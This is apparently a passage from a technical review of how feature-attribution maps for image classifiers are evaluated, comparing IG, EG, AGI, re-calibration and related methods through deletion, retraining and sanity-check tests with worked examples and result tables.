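Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a photograph, so researchers test maps indirectly. Most tests change pixels in order of their attribution scores and record how the network's output changes. Every test depends on assumptions about what it means to remove a pixel, and a method can score best because it depends on the same assumptions.

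### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test starts from the photograph and replaces its pixels with a fill-in colour, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is good, the class score falls quickly. The insertion test starts from an image that contains only the fill-in colour and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the class score rise quickly. Write $x_K$ for the image that keeps the photograph's pixels in the set $K$ and has the fill-in colour everywhere else. If $T_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and $L_k$ the $k$ lowest-ranked, the two scores are

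$$\text{Insertion} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_c(x_{T_k}), \qquad \text{Deletion} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_c(x_{L_{n-k}})$$

A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

The main flaw of both tests is that the network never saw half-painted photographs in training, so the class score may fall because the image looks strange, even if the deleted pixels did not matter. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used the features of a ResNet50 to measure how far the test images were from the training images. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it. They conclude that insertion mostly measures how a network responds to strange images, and that deletion could be reliable with a better fill-in.

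By contrast, Pan and colleagues discount very low deletion scores and base their case for AGI on insertion. Insertion seems to be the less reliable basis for a ranking, because Picard's group measured the effect it warns about, whereas Pan's group cites earlier work for its objection to deletion.

Another problem is that a deleted pixel's neighbours still reveal roughly what it was, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out. Deleting scattered pixels therefore removes little information, even if the network relied on every one of them. Sturmfels and his co-authors also tried deleting a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the references then did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores, probably because most ImageNet objects are in the middle of the picture.

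### DiffID

DiffID compares two images that keep the same number of pixels, one with the highest-ranked and one with the lowest-ranked:

$$\text{DiffID}(k) = S_c(x_{T_k}) - S_c(x_{L_k})$$

Averaged over all $k$, this is essentially the insertion score minus the deletion score if both use the same fill-in. A random ranking scores about zero.

Yang and colleagues introduced the test in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*. They argue that painting distorts both images, so subtracting one output from the other cancels much of the distortion. Their printed definition mistakenly compares an image that receives the top $1-\delta$ of the pixels with an image that loses the bottom $\delta$. These are the same image, so every map would score zero. They evidently meant the formula above.

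The cancellation is incomplete because the two images have the same number of painted pixels in different arrangements. If the highest-ranked pixels form one patch and the lowest-ranked ones are scattered, one image looks like a cropped photograph and the other like static. Picard and colleagues tested the difference between insertion and deletion on 12 attribution methods with 10 fill-ins, using 14,000 maps for a ResNet50. The methods' ranking still changed with the fill-in. An earlier study had found this measure stable, but Picard's group says that study tried only fill-ins that remove little information.

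### How the fill-in colour can pick the winner

A deletion test that paints pixels black can't measure the importance of pixels that are already black, and IG with a black reference has the same problem. For example, painting over a killer whale's black flank changes nothing, so a map gets no credit for finding the flank.

The two-pixel classifier $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$ from the section on guarantees illustrates this. The input is a bright pixel beside a dark one, and the classifier's output is 1. The table gives the output after deleting one pixel, and a lower output is better.

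| Pixel deleted first | Black fill-in | Mid-grey fill-in | White fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dark pixel | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

IG with a black reference ranks the bright pixel first, so it scores better with black paint and worse with white. IG with a white reference does the reverse. The network and the two maps don't change, so which map scores better depends only on the paint color.

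For a linear classifier, no map can get a lower deletion score than IG with the fill-in as its reference. Painting pixel $i$ with the colour $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is the pixel's IG score with $b$ as the reference, and the deletion score is lowest when the biggest drops come first. Averaging IG over many references gives the same map here as using the average reference, which is mid-grey for IG-Uniform and the average training image for EG. A mid-grey fill-in therefore favours IG-Uniform, and filling in with the average training image favours EG.

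Picard and colleagues prove that when deleted pixels are filled with black, the best ranking depends on the weights $w_i$ times the pixel values. They also consider a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, and conclude that the best map ranks pixels by weight alone, from highest to lowest. That order appears to be backwards. The noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the output is lowest if the test starts with the most negative weights. This correction doesn't change their broader point that the best ranking depends on how the test alters deleted pixels.

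The same group also found the effect on a ResNet50. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed greatly depending on which of 11 fill-ins they used. The insertion ranking was much steadier. Their explanation is that insertion rewards any map that quickly makes the strange starting image look familiar, whatever colour that image is.

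When Picard's group showed the network images made entirely of one fill-in, it confidently predicted some class for most of them, even though a fill-in is supposed to contain no information. Fill-ins that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images. Repainting the gap with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generative model replaces deleted snow with more snow, and the class score stays high even though the map marked the right pixels.

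One proposal is to compute a separate fill-in for each network by adjusting an image until the features in the network's next-to-last layer are close to zero. These fill-ins removed more information than standard ones while staying closer to the training data. But a fill-in designed for one network makes scores harder to compare between networks.

Setting deleted pixels to zero is also ambiguous in these tests. In raw pixel values, zero means black, but after the usual scaling for ImageNet networks, it means the average colour of the training images. Two groups that both set deleted pixels to zero may therefore be running different tests.

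### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with test images that are unlike the training images. It paints over the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network has seen painted-over pixels in training, a fall in accuracy should mean that the original pixels carried information about the class.

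In their tests on ImageNet and two other photograph collections, deleting the pixels that IG ranked highest did no more damage than deleting random ones. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the input didn't help, although it took 15 times as much computation. Squaring each map before averaging worked far better and clearly beat random deletion, but this result may not carry over to the IG-SQ used in the five-method comparison.

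ROAR also showed that neighbouring pixels preserve much of the information in deleted ones. After Hooker's group deleted a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet picture, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% on intact pictures. A map with scattered high scores is therefore at a disadvantage in ROAR, even if it is right about the original network. The squared maps may do well partly because their highest scores lie close together.

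Retraining also has a flaw, which Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate with two nearly identical features. If a network uses only one of them, an accurate map will credit only that one. Once that feature is deleted, a retrained network can use the other and do just as well, so the accurate map gets a bad score. ROAR measures what information the data contain, which may differ from what the original network used.

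The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the image's class. If a map outlines a killer whale perfectly, deletion leaves a whale-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to classify the image from that shape. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ROAD, a test that fills the holes in a way meant to hide their shape.

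DiffROAR trains one network on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the lowest-ranked, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. It has the same weaknesses as ROAR. In the five-method comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 (a small residual network) on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They report that they then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on the altered images. A fine-tuned network keeps some of what it learned from complete images, so fine-tuning does less than training from scratch to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

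### Sensitivity-n and the sanity checks

Sensitivity-n tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It sets a random group of $n$ pixels to zero and compares the fall in the class score with the sum of those pixels' attributions. The two would be equal for every group if the map were perfect by this measure. No method achieves that on a deep network, so testers report the correlation between the two across groups. Yang and colleagues drew 100 random groups at each size, from 10% to 90% of the pixels, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

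Setting deleted pixels to zero also favours methods with a zero reference here. For a linear classifier, it changes the output by the sum of the deleted pixels' $w_ix_i$, which are IG's scores with a zero reference, so IG has a correlation of exactly 1. EG's scores are $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}'_i)$ and will usually correlate less well. Another problem is that deleting half of a photograph's pixels at random makes every version look like static, and the correlation then depends on small differences between outputs that may all be near zero.

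Sanity checks test whether a map depends on the network. One check replaces the trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer from the output backwards. Another trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can only memorise the pictures. The map should change a great deal in both cases. An edge detector fails because it draws the same outlines for any network.

Passing this test proves little, however, because a program that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass. EG and the noise methods have the same problem when they use few samples, because their maps then change between runs on the same network. Suppose an EG map of the original network correlates at 0.1 with the map of a randomized network. That shows a real difference if two EG maps of the original network correlate at 0.5, but almost nothing if they correlate at 0.12. A fair check would report both the correlation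 between runs on the same network and the correlation with the randomized network.

Yang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between maps from networks trained on true labels and maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. In the caption to their results, they describe larger correlations as better. This contradicts the purpose of the check and their discussion, where they count a larger change in the map as an improvement.

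A map that fails the test may still be correct. Sturmfels and colleagues added scattered noise to pictures of handwritten digits and made its brightness encode the digit. A network learned to identify the digit from the noise with over 99% accuracy. Its EG map was correct but looked just like an untrained network's map.

### Tests with a known answer

A different approach is to create data in which only certain features predict the label. An accurate network has to rely on those features, so the tester knows that a good map should highlight them (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021).

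In an example with handwritten digits, Sturmfels and colleagues painted a patch in the top left corner of each picture, with a brightness of 0 for the digit 0, rising in equal steps to 255 for the digit 9. The network again exceeded 99% accuracy, and removing the patch from the test pictures confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. EG's maps highlighted the patch, while an edge detector highlighted the digit. The edge detector's map would look more convincing to anyone who didn't know about the patch.

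The example also favours EG over IG with a black reference for an unstated reason. For the digit 0 the patch is black, so IG with that reference must score it zero, even though the network uses it.

The weakness of this approach is that the network learns from artificial data, so a method that finds an isolated patch may still do badly on a classifier that combines fur, shape and background.

### What the inventors found

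*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares references on Inception V4, using 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly and 500 samples per map. The deletion test replaced pixels with either a mean colour or a blurred copy of the picture. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other references, and the blurred reference matched them when the test used blurring.

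This is roughly what we would expect from the fill-in argument, since a mean colour is close to the average of many training images and not far from mid-grey, the average of uniform noise. Sturmfels and colleagues suspected such an effect and asked whether uniform noise would do even better if the test also filled pixels with noise, but they left that experiment for later work. All three authors helped to invent EG, though they present these results cautiously and don't declare a winner.

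Pan and colleagues compared AGI with the plain gradient at the input and with IG using a black reference, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column for each network is calculated from their scores.

| Method | Inception V3: insertion | Deletion | Difference | ResNet152: insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.501 | 0.407 | 0.056 | 0.351 |
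| IG, black reference | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| AGI, 20 false classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.060 | 0.443 |

AGI has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score on both networks. Its insertion lead over IG is large, but its lead over the plain gradient on Inception V3 is only 0.024, although AGI uses up to 800 backward passes and the plain gradient uses one. With 10 false classes, AGI scored 0.532, below the plain gradient. AGI's advantage is much clearer on ResNet152.

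Much of the large gap between AGI and IG comes from IG's poor insertion scores, which are far below those of the plain gradient. Other studies find that IG matches or beats the plain gradient, so something in this set-up may have hurt IG. The fill-in is unlikely to be the cause, because if the blank starting image was black, it should have helped a method with a black reference.

Pan's group shows the sanity checks on only one picture, without measurements. AGI's map changes visibly with random weights and with random labels, whereas the map from guided backpropagation, an older method that passes back only positive gradients, barely changes with random labels. This shows that AGI does more than detect edges in that picture, but little else.

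### IG, EG and AGI on 50,000 photographs

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* reports a much larger comparison, on the whole ImageNet validation set. Yang and colleagues gave IG, EG and AGI a nominal budget of 20 gradients each, which for AGI meant a single false class. The scores are fractions of the network's original output, and the differences are again calculated from these scores.

| Method | VGG-16: insertion | Deletion | Difference | ResNet-34: insertion | Deletion | Difference |
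|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.356 | −0.001 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.489 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

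EG beats IG on both tests and both networks. AGI does better than EG on insertion but worse on deletion. When the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score, AGI leads on VGG-16 and EG leads on ResNet-34. Using only one false class may have hurt AGI's results.

Yang and colleagues' method, Local Path Integration, does not always score best, although they claim that all their results show it consistently outperforming the other methods. In their table, the plain gradient on ResNet-34 has a deletion score of 0.175, far better than Local Path Integration's 0.257, and the largest difference between insertion and deletion. Their separate DiffID results could still favour Local Path Integration if the two experiments used different fill-ins.

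IG's deletion score of 0.425 on ResNet-34 is suspicious because it is worse than the 0.356 for random scores. If it is correct, IG's top pixels mattered less to the network than pixels chosen at random. The figure may be a misprint, but IG also barely beats random scores on VGG-16. The paper doesn't state whether the tests ranked pixels by signed or absolute scores, which could change IG's results considerably.

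With 50,000 photographs, chance alone is unlikely to explain even small differences in score. The fill-in, the network and the treatment of signs affect the scores more than chance does, and a larger sample doesn't reduce their influence.

### All five methods with the same budget

The five-method comparison by Yang and colleagues should be the best source for a ranking. It runs all five methods on the same networks with the same nominal budget. Few other studies use so many kinds of test:

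| Test | Network | Images |
|---|---|---|
| DiffID | VGG-16 and ResNet-34 | ImageNet validation set |
| DiffROAR | PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Sensitivity-n | VGG-16 and ResNet-34; PreActResNet-18 | 1,000 ImageNet photographs; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Shuffled labels | Networks trained on true and shuffled labels | Example maps and rank correlations |
| Random weights | Inception V3 | Example maps from ImageNet |

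However, the study was designed to compare the signed and absolute maps of each method with a re-calibrated version of the same method. It plots the results as curves, and the discussion doesn't rank the five unmodified methods. Yang and colleagues conclude from the DiffID curves that all five rely heavily on absolute values, so a ranking of signed maps could differ from a ranking of absolute ones.

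On a single photograph explained with VGG-16, IG-SG has the lowest, and therefore best, deletion score of the five methods in every version, whether signed, absolute or re-calibrated. AGI has the worst or second-worst. One photograph can't establish a ranking, but the result fits the earlier estimate that with only ten references, the sizes of IG-SG's attribution scores mostly follow the sizes of the gradients. The plain gradient also did very well on deletion for ResNet-34. Deletion may simply favor maps that highlight the pixels the network is most sensitive to at the input.

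### Does the ranking survive a change of data or network?

Kim and colleagues compared their own method, Spectral IG, with IG and AGI. Spectral IG keeps a single black reference but replaces the straight line with a path that adds the strongest patterns of the picture first and the fine detail last. The table gives DiffID scores, where higher is better. Gradient × input is the plain gradient multiplied by the pixel value. IG used 200 steps and AGI used 15 iterations.

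| Photographs | Network | Gradient × input | IG | AGI | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.104 | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.188 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 0.138 | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.378 |
| Pet breeds | ResNet18 | 0.238 | 0.379 | 0.279 | 0.521 |
| Pet breeds | VGG16 | 0.406 | 0.526 | 0.445 | 0.653 |
| Pet breeds | Inception V3 | 0.226 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.533 |
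| Flower species | ResNet18 | 0.122 | 0.177 | 0.014 | 0.253 |
| Flower species | VGG16 | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.141 | 0.322 |
| Flower species | Inception V3 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.079 | 0.282 |

AGI keeps a narrow lead over IG on two of the three networks on ImageNet, but loses to IG on all three on pets and flowers. For flowers with ResNet18, it scores hardly better than a random ranking. IG2, which also uses an altered copy of the input as its reference, scores only 0.019 in the same test. The problem may therefore lie in such references and not just in AGI's settings, although IG2 beats IG on pets.

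Kim's later study differs most from Pan's AGI paper on Inception V3 with ImageNet, which both tested. The AGI paper reports insertion scores of 0.294 for IG and 0.561 for AGI, while the later study reports 0.307 and 0.310. IG had the better deletion score in the AGI paper, 0.032 to AGI's 0.048, but AGI had the better one in the later study, 0.092 to IG's 0.116. Differences in the fill-in, the number of false classes or the sample of photographs might explain this, but either paper read alone would give the wrong idea of how secure its ranking is.

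Spectral IG uses one black reference and beats both methods in every row, so high scores don't require many references. It takes only about 16% longer than IG. Kim's group developed the method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Its path also starts with coarse structure, which may produce compact maps that score highly on deletion tests. However, the group reports similar gains on ROAD and when comparing the maps with object outlines.

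There is less evidence on EG. It beat IG in the study with 50,000 photographs, where both had the same budget, but IG with 128 steps beat EG with a single draw when Hesse and colleagues tested AlexNet. IG-Uniform beat IG with a black reference in Goh's perturbation test, which filled the deleted windows with uniform noise. Kim's comparison includes neither EG nor the noise methods.

All these networks are convolutional, and their designs are about ten years old. None of the studies above tests any of the five methods on a vision transformer. The self-guided study included one, but tested only plain IG and its own method. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings change with the fill-in on a vision transformer too, so repeating the old tests on newer networks won't produce a stable ranking.

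Picard's group notes that removal is somewhat better defined on transformers, because a tester can leave a patch out instead of painting over it. But the gradients may need correcting first. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes LibraGrad, which balances the flow of gradients through a transformer and improves gradient-based maps in general. If this correction helps some of the five methods more than others, their ranking on a transformer could depend on whether the tester applies it.

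## Why do the methods need absolute values, and can that be repaired?

Signed maps from all five methods look noisy. Yang and colleagues point out that the scores switch sign from one pixel to the next, even within patches of nearly uniform colour. Researchers therefore often take absolute values before they show or test a map. This continues in recent work such as *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), where every method compared, including IG, produces a map without negative values.

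Yang and colleagues object to taking absolute values. First, dropping the signs changes the ranking of the pixels. With scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, the third pixel moves from last place to first. Second, completeness and the other axioms hold for the signed scores, so we can't claim them for a map of absolute values. Their remedy, re-calibration, discards gradient terms that would count against a pixel, so no pixel gets a negative score.

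### Why neighbouring scores change sign

Unstable gradients and too few references make signs flip at random, but some of the flipping is correct. Convolutional networks contain filters that detect edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. A simple one multiplies three adjacent pixels by −1, 2 and −1 and adds the results. In a flat region of brightness 0.5, IG with a black reference gives the three pixels scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. These correctly sum to 0, the filter's output. Their absolute values sum to 2, which makes the flat region look important.

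Each pixel has a separate score for each of its three colour channels, so the result also depends on when the absolute value is taken. If the scores are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1, summing them and then taking the absolute value gives 0.1, while taking absolute values first and then summing gives 0.7. Two absolute maps of the same image can therefore differ just because of this order. For its plain gradient maps, *AGOP as Explanation* takes absolute values first.

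### The case for absolute values

A pixel with a strongly negative score also matters to the output. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the cat may lower the probability of "dog". An absolute map shows the cat to someone who wants to know which parts of the picture affect that probability, while a signed ranking puts the cat's pixels last, below pixels that have no effect.

Taking the absolute value removes more useful information from IG scores than from plain gradients. The sign of a plain gradient shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the class score. A black ball on a white background and a white ball on a black one can have opposite gradients, although both support "ball", so the sign is of little use to most readers. The sign of an IG score shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the output, which is often what the reader wants to know.

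Yang and colleagues found that all five methods rely heavily on absolute values on DiffID. This is surprising because the best deletion order for a linear classifier is a signed ranking. If dropping the signs improves the result, the signs in these maps probably contain more noise than information, at least with 50 gradient evaluations per map.

### How re-calibration works

Re-calibration starts from the idea that each pixel needs its own reference. Yang and colleagues reason that the absence of a feature should lower the class score. A pixel's desired reference is therefore darker than the input if brightening the pixel raises the score, and brighter if brightening lowers it. AGI also follows the gradient to find a reference, but it moves the whole image along one path, whereas re-calibration lets each pixel have its own path and reference.

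The program never computes these desired references. It takes the references that IG-Uniform, EG or another method already supplies and checks whether each one lies on the correct side of the input. For pixel $i$ at an interpolation point $\tilde x$, the check is

$$(x_i - \tilde x_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c(\tilde x)}{\partial x_i} \ge 0$$

If the gradient is positive, the point passes when its pixel is darker than the input's. If the gradient is negative, the point passes when its pixel is brighter. There are two versions, one that checks single interpolation points and another that checks whole references:

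```
SINGLE POINTS, for each pixel i:
    kept = empty list
    for each reference and each interpolation point p on its path:
        term = (x_i - p_i) * (gradient of S_c at p)_i
        if term >= 0: add term to kept
    score_i = 2 * average of kept

WHOLE REFERENCES, for each pixel i:
    kept = empty list
    for each reference ref:
        g    = average of (gradient of S_c)_i along the path
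        term = (x_i - ref_i) * g
        if term >= 0: add term to kept
    score_i = average of kept
```

Neither version needs extra backward passes, because both reuse the gradients that the original method computed. The printed pseudocode for whole references never resets the sum of gradients between references, which is evidently an oversight. It is also not entirely clear from the paper whether the final average is over the kept terms or all terms. The code above averages the kept terms, as the description suggests. Dividing by the number of all terms instead would make the score of a pixel with one kept term out of 50 lower by a factor of 50.

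The whole-reference check is looser because a reference can pass if its average gradient has the right sign, even if several of its interpolation points would fail. Yang and colleagues present this check as a more efficient approximation that needs fewer references and less memory. Both checks keep the same terms for EG, which takes only one point per reference.

### The factor of 2

The single-point version uses the distance from the input to each interpolation point, while IG uses the full distance from the input to the reference. Lemma 1 in the paper connects the two. Because the interpolation points are evenly spaced, the full distance is twice their average distance from the input.

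With $n$ points, the average is $(n+1)/(2n)$ of the full distance, which is 0.6 for the five points per reference that IG-Uniform used. Doubling then gives 1.2 instead of 1. This error is the same for every pixel if all points pass the check, so it wouldn't change the ranking by itself.

A more serious problem is that the lemma is about the average distance, but the program averages the distance times the gradient. Even if every point passes, the single-point version computes

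$$2(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The formula multiplies the gradients by $2(1-\alpha)$, a factor that IG doesn't have. This doubles the gradients next to the reference and shrinks those next to the input almost to zero. For $\min(x, 1)$ with input 2 and reference 0, the formula gives 1.5, although the output rises by only 1. For $\max(x-1, 0)$, whose output also rises by 1 but in the second half of the line, it gives 0.5. The attributions of two pixels that contributed equally can therefore differ by a factor of three, even before re-calibration discards anything. The whole-reference version uses the full distance and doesn't have this problem.

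### Where the negative evidence goes

A term is negative if, at that interpolation point, moving the pixel towards its value in the input lowers the class score. Re-calibration removes exactly these terms, so its maps contain no negative scores by construction. The absence of negative scores is therefore not evidence that the method identifies the cause of the original sign flips.

Re-calibration also brings absolute values back at an earlier stage. For any number $h$,

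$$\max(h, 0) = \frac{h + |h|}{2}$$

If the program divides by the number of all terms, the re-calibrated score is half the signed average plus half the average of the terms' absolute values. The absolute values are taken before averaging, not after.

This affects how the map responds to noise. Suppose a pixel's exact EG score is zero and its single draws have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An absolute map gives it 0.11 on average after 50 draws, and this falls towards zero with more draws. The average of the kept terms is about 0.80, and more draws only make that figure more precise.

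A linear model shows what the re-calibrated scores measure. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives two natural ways to attribute such a model's output, by the weight alone or by the weight times the input value. In this example, four pixels A, B, C and D have weights 1, 3, −2 and 0 and values 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the output is $1 + 0.6 - 1.2 = 0.4$. The table gives expected scores, with $\sigma = 0.15$ for the Gaussian references centred on the input. The two versions of re-calibration agree here, apart from the small error of the factor 2.

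| Calculation | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference, signed | 1 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The same, absolute | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| The same, re-calibrated | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| IG-Uniform, signed | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| IG-Uniform, re-calibrated | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| IG-SG, noisy reference, signed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG-SG, noisy reference, re-calibrated | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.72 |
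| Absolute gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | – |

With a black reference, the re-calibrated map gives every pixel with a negative weight a score of zero. C therefore gets the same score as D, which has no effect on the output, even though C changed the output more than any other pixel. With uniform noise, B has the most negative signed score, −0.9, because its weight is positive and it is darker than most noise pixels. But its re-calibrated score is +0.3, which comes from the one in five noise pixels that are darker than B.

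With Gaussian references, a signed term is $-\varepsilon_i w_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise and $w_i$ the weight. Half of these terms are negative, and the average of the rest is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;|w_i| \approx 0.80\,\sigma\,|w_i|$$

Re-calibrated IG-SG therefore ranks pixels by the absolute value of the gradient. A plain gradient map does the same with one backward pass and no sampling error. In a deep network, the re-calibrated score also averages over gradients at nearby noisy images, which may smooth out some instability. But when the noise is small, the score is still close to an absolute gradient map.

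This also explains why re-calibration should help IG-SG in tests. On a linear model the gradient terms cancel, so the absolute map shows only sampling error, which gives a rough estimate of $|w_i|$. The re-calibrated score estimates the same quantity more steadily. With ten references, it typically varies by about 35% of its mean between runs, compared with 76% for the absolute map.

### The gains in the tests

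Yang and colleagues report that re-calibration improved all five methods on DiffID over both their signed and absolute maps. IG-Uniform, IG-SG and AGI gained the most on ImageNet, and the gains for EG and IG-SQ were smaller but still considerable. The re-calibrated methods also beat the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, FullGrad and IG with one reference. The same group introduced DiffID, so results on the other tests are a useful check.

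On DiffROAR, which retrains the network, re-calibration generally improved all five methods, though the curves were more irregular. On Sensitivity-n, it generally raised the correlation between the scores of a group of pixels and the effect of removing that group. In the ImageNet results for this test, the comparison is with signed maps. On the small CIFAR images, the gains came when fewer pixels were removed.

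The Sensitivity-n result is harder to explain than the others. A map without negative scores cannot predict that removing a pixel will raise the output. In the linear example, setting C to zero raises the output by 1.2, but the re-calibrated scores predict no change or a fall. Signed IG with a black reference predicts every change in that example correctly. The gain on real networks therefore suggests that the original signed maps were poor, and doesn't show that negative effects are rare.

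In the sanity checks, re-calibrated maps changed more than the signed or absolute originals when Yang's group trained a network on shuffled labels. They also changed more visibly when the group randomized Inception V3's weights layer by layer, at least in the published examples for IG-Uniform, IG-SG and IG-SQ. These results are consistent with the linear analysis, since any map that closely follows the size of the gradient should respond to new weights.

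The group also used re-calibrated EG as a penalty during training, with five references per image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks classified noisy images more accurately than networks trained with the ordinary EG penalty. This practical benefit doesn't show that re-calibrated EG explains networks accurately, because a penalty can make a network more robust even if the attributions it uses are inaccurate.

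The test that varied the number of references for re-calibrated IG-Uniform also compared the whole-reference and single-point versions of re-calibration. Both greatly improved on the original map. On ResNet-34, the whole-reference version scored high with few references, while the single-point version needed many. On VGG-16, the whole-reference version did not beat the single-point version. Yang and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's more complicated decision surface, which makes the integral along a straight line harder to estimate accurately. ResNet-34 has shortcut connections between layers that flatten the surface.

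That explanation is plausible, but the two versions also weight the gradients differently. The single-point version gives more weight to gradients near the reference, and this might happen to suit VGG-16. Running the whole-reference check with the same weighting would separate the two effects.

A comparison with the absolute gradient averaged over the same interpolation points is missing. That baseline would take the same compute, and the comparison would show whether choosing valid points adds anything to taking absolute values early. The published comparison with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad doesn't show this, because those methods take their gradients at different images.

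Yang and colleagues admit that re-calibration risks violating completeness. It does so in the linear example, where the black-reference scores sum to 1.6 but the output rose by 0.4. Removing negative terms from the original IG scores can only raise the total. They also concede that the available tests are too ambiguous to measure precisely how much each of their ideas contributes.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

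No independent group appears to have published a replication. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, but three of that paper's four authors also wrote the re-calibration paper. They train a network to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. In an image with the trigger, they then replace the pixels scored highest in the attribution map with those of the clean original. If those pixels cover the trigger, the network returns to the correct class.

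This test is well suited to the question of signs because the trigger raises the chosen class's score, so a correct signed map should give the trigger a positive total. Signed and absolute maps highlighted different regions, especially in small images. In this benchmark, re-calibration helped IG-SG, IG-Uniform, AGI and Local Path Integration, but it worked less well as the average pixel value fell. The linear example may explain why. Under uniform noise, a pixel's re-calibrated score depends on its brightness, and dark pixels with positive weights score low.

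The trigger test can't show whether re-calibration handles negative evidence properly, because a good map only has to highlight pixels that raise the score. A pattern trained to lower the score of one class would test that.

### Weighting by squared gradients

Other researchers have tried to make IG less noisy by changing how each step's change in output is divided among the pixels. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) split each step along the path into two parts. The first follows the gradient until the output reaches its value at the end of the step. The second moves between images with the same output, so they call it the noise direction and discard it. This leaves the rule from the section on gradient budgets, which divides the change in output in proportion to the squared gradients.

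The discarded part can still contain real effects that cancel. In the linear example, the path from black to the input raises the output by 0.4. Along the noise direction, A raises the output by 0.97, B raises it by 0.34 and C lowers it by 1.31, which sum to zero. Treating these effects as noise means assuming that contributions don't need an explanation if they cancel.

IDGI keeps completeness but gives up linearity, as Yang, Wang and Bilgic acknowledge. It also loses the sign of each pixel's own contribution. At each step, every score takes the sign of the change in output, so if the output rises all along the path, the map has no negative scores, and even a pixel that lowered the output gets a positive score.

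*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* replaces IDGI's rule with a softmax over the squared gradients. For a step that changes the output by $d$, pixel $i$ receives

$$\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}\;d$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method (ERIG) spreads the credit. A high temperature gives all pixels nearly the same share, and a low one gives almost everything to the largest gradients. The formula is the most even division that still puts a required amount of weight on sensitive pixels. In the experiments, $\tau = 3$ worked well on several networks.

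The table shows the results of both methods on the four-pixel example with a black reference. The last row is for a variant of ERIG that multiplies each share by the sign of the pixel's gradient.

| Calculation | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, signed | 1 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| IDGI | 0.029 | 0.257 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | 0.021 | 0.306 | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.4 |
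| ERIG with gradient signs | 0.021 | 0.306 | −0.058 | 0 | 0.269 |

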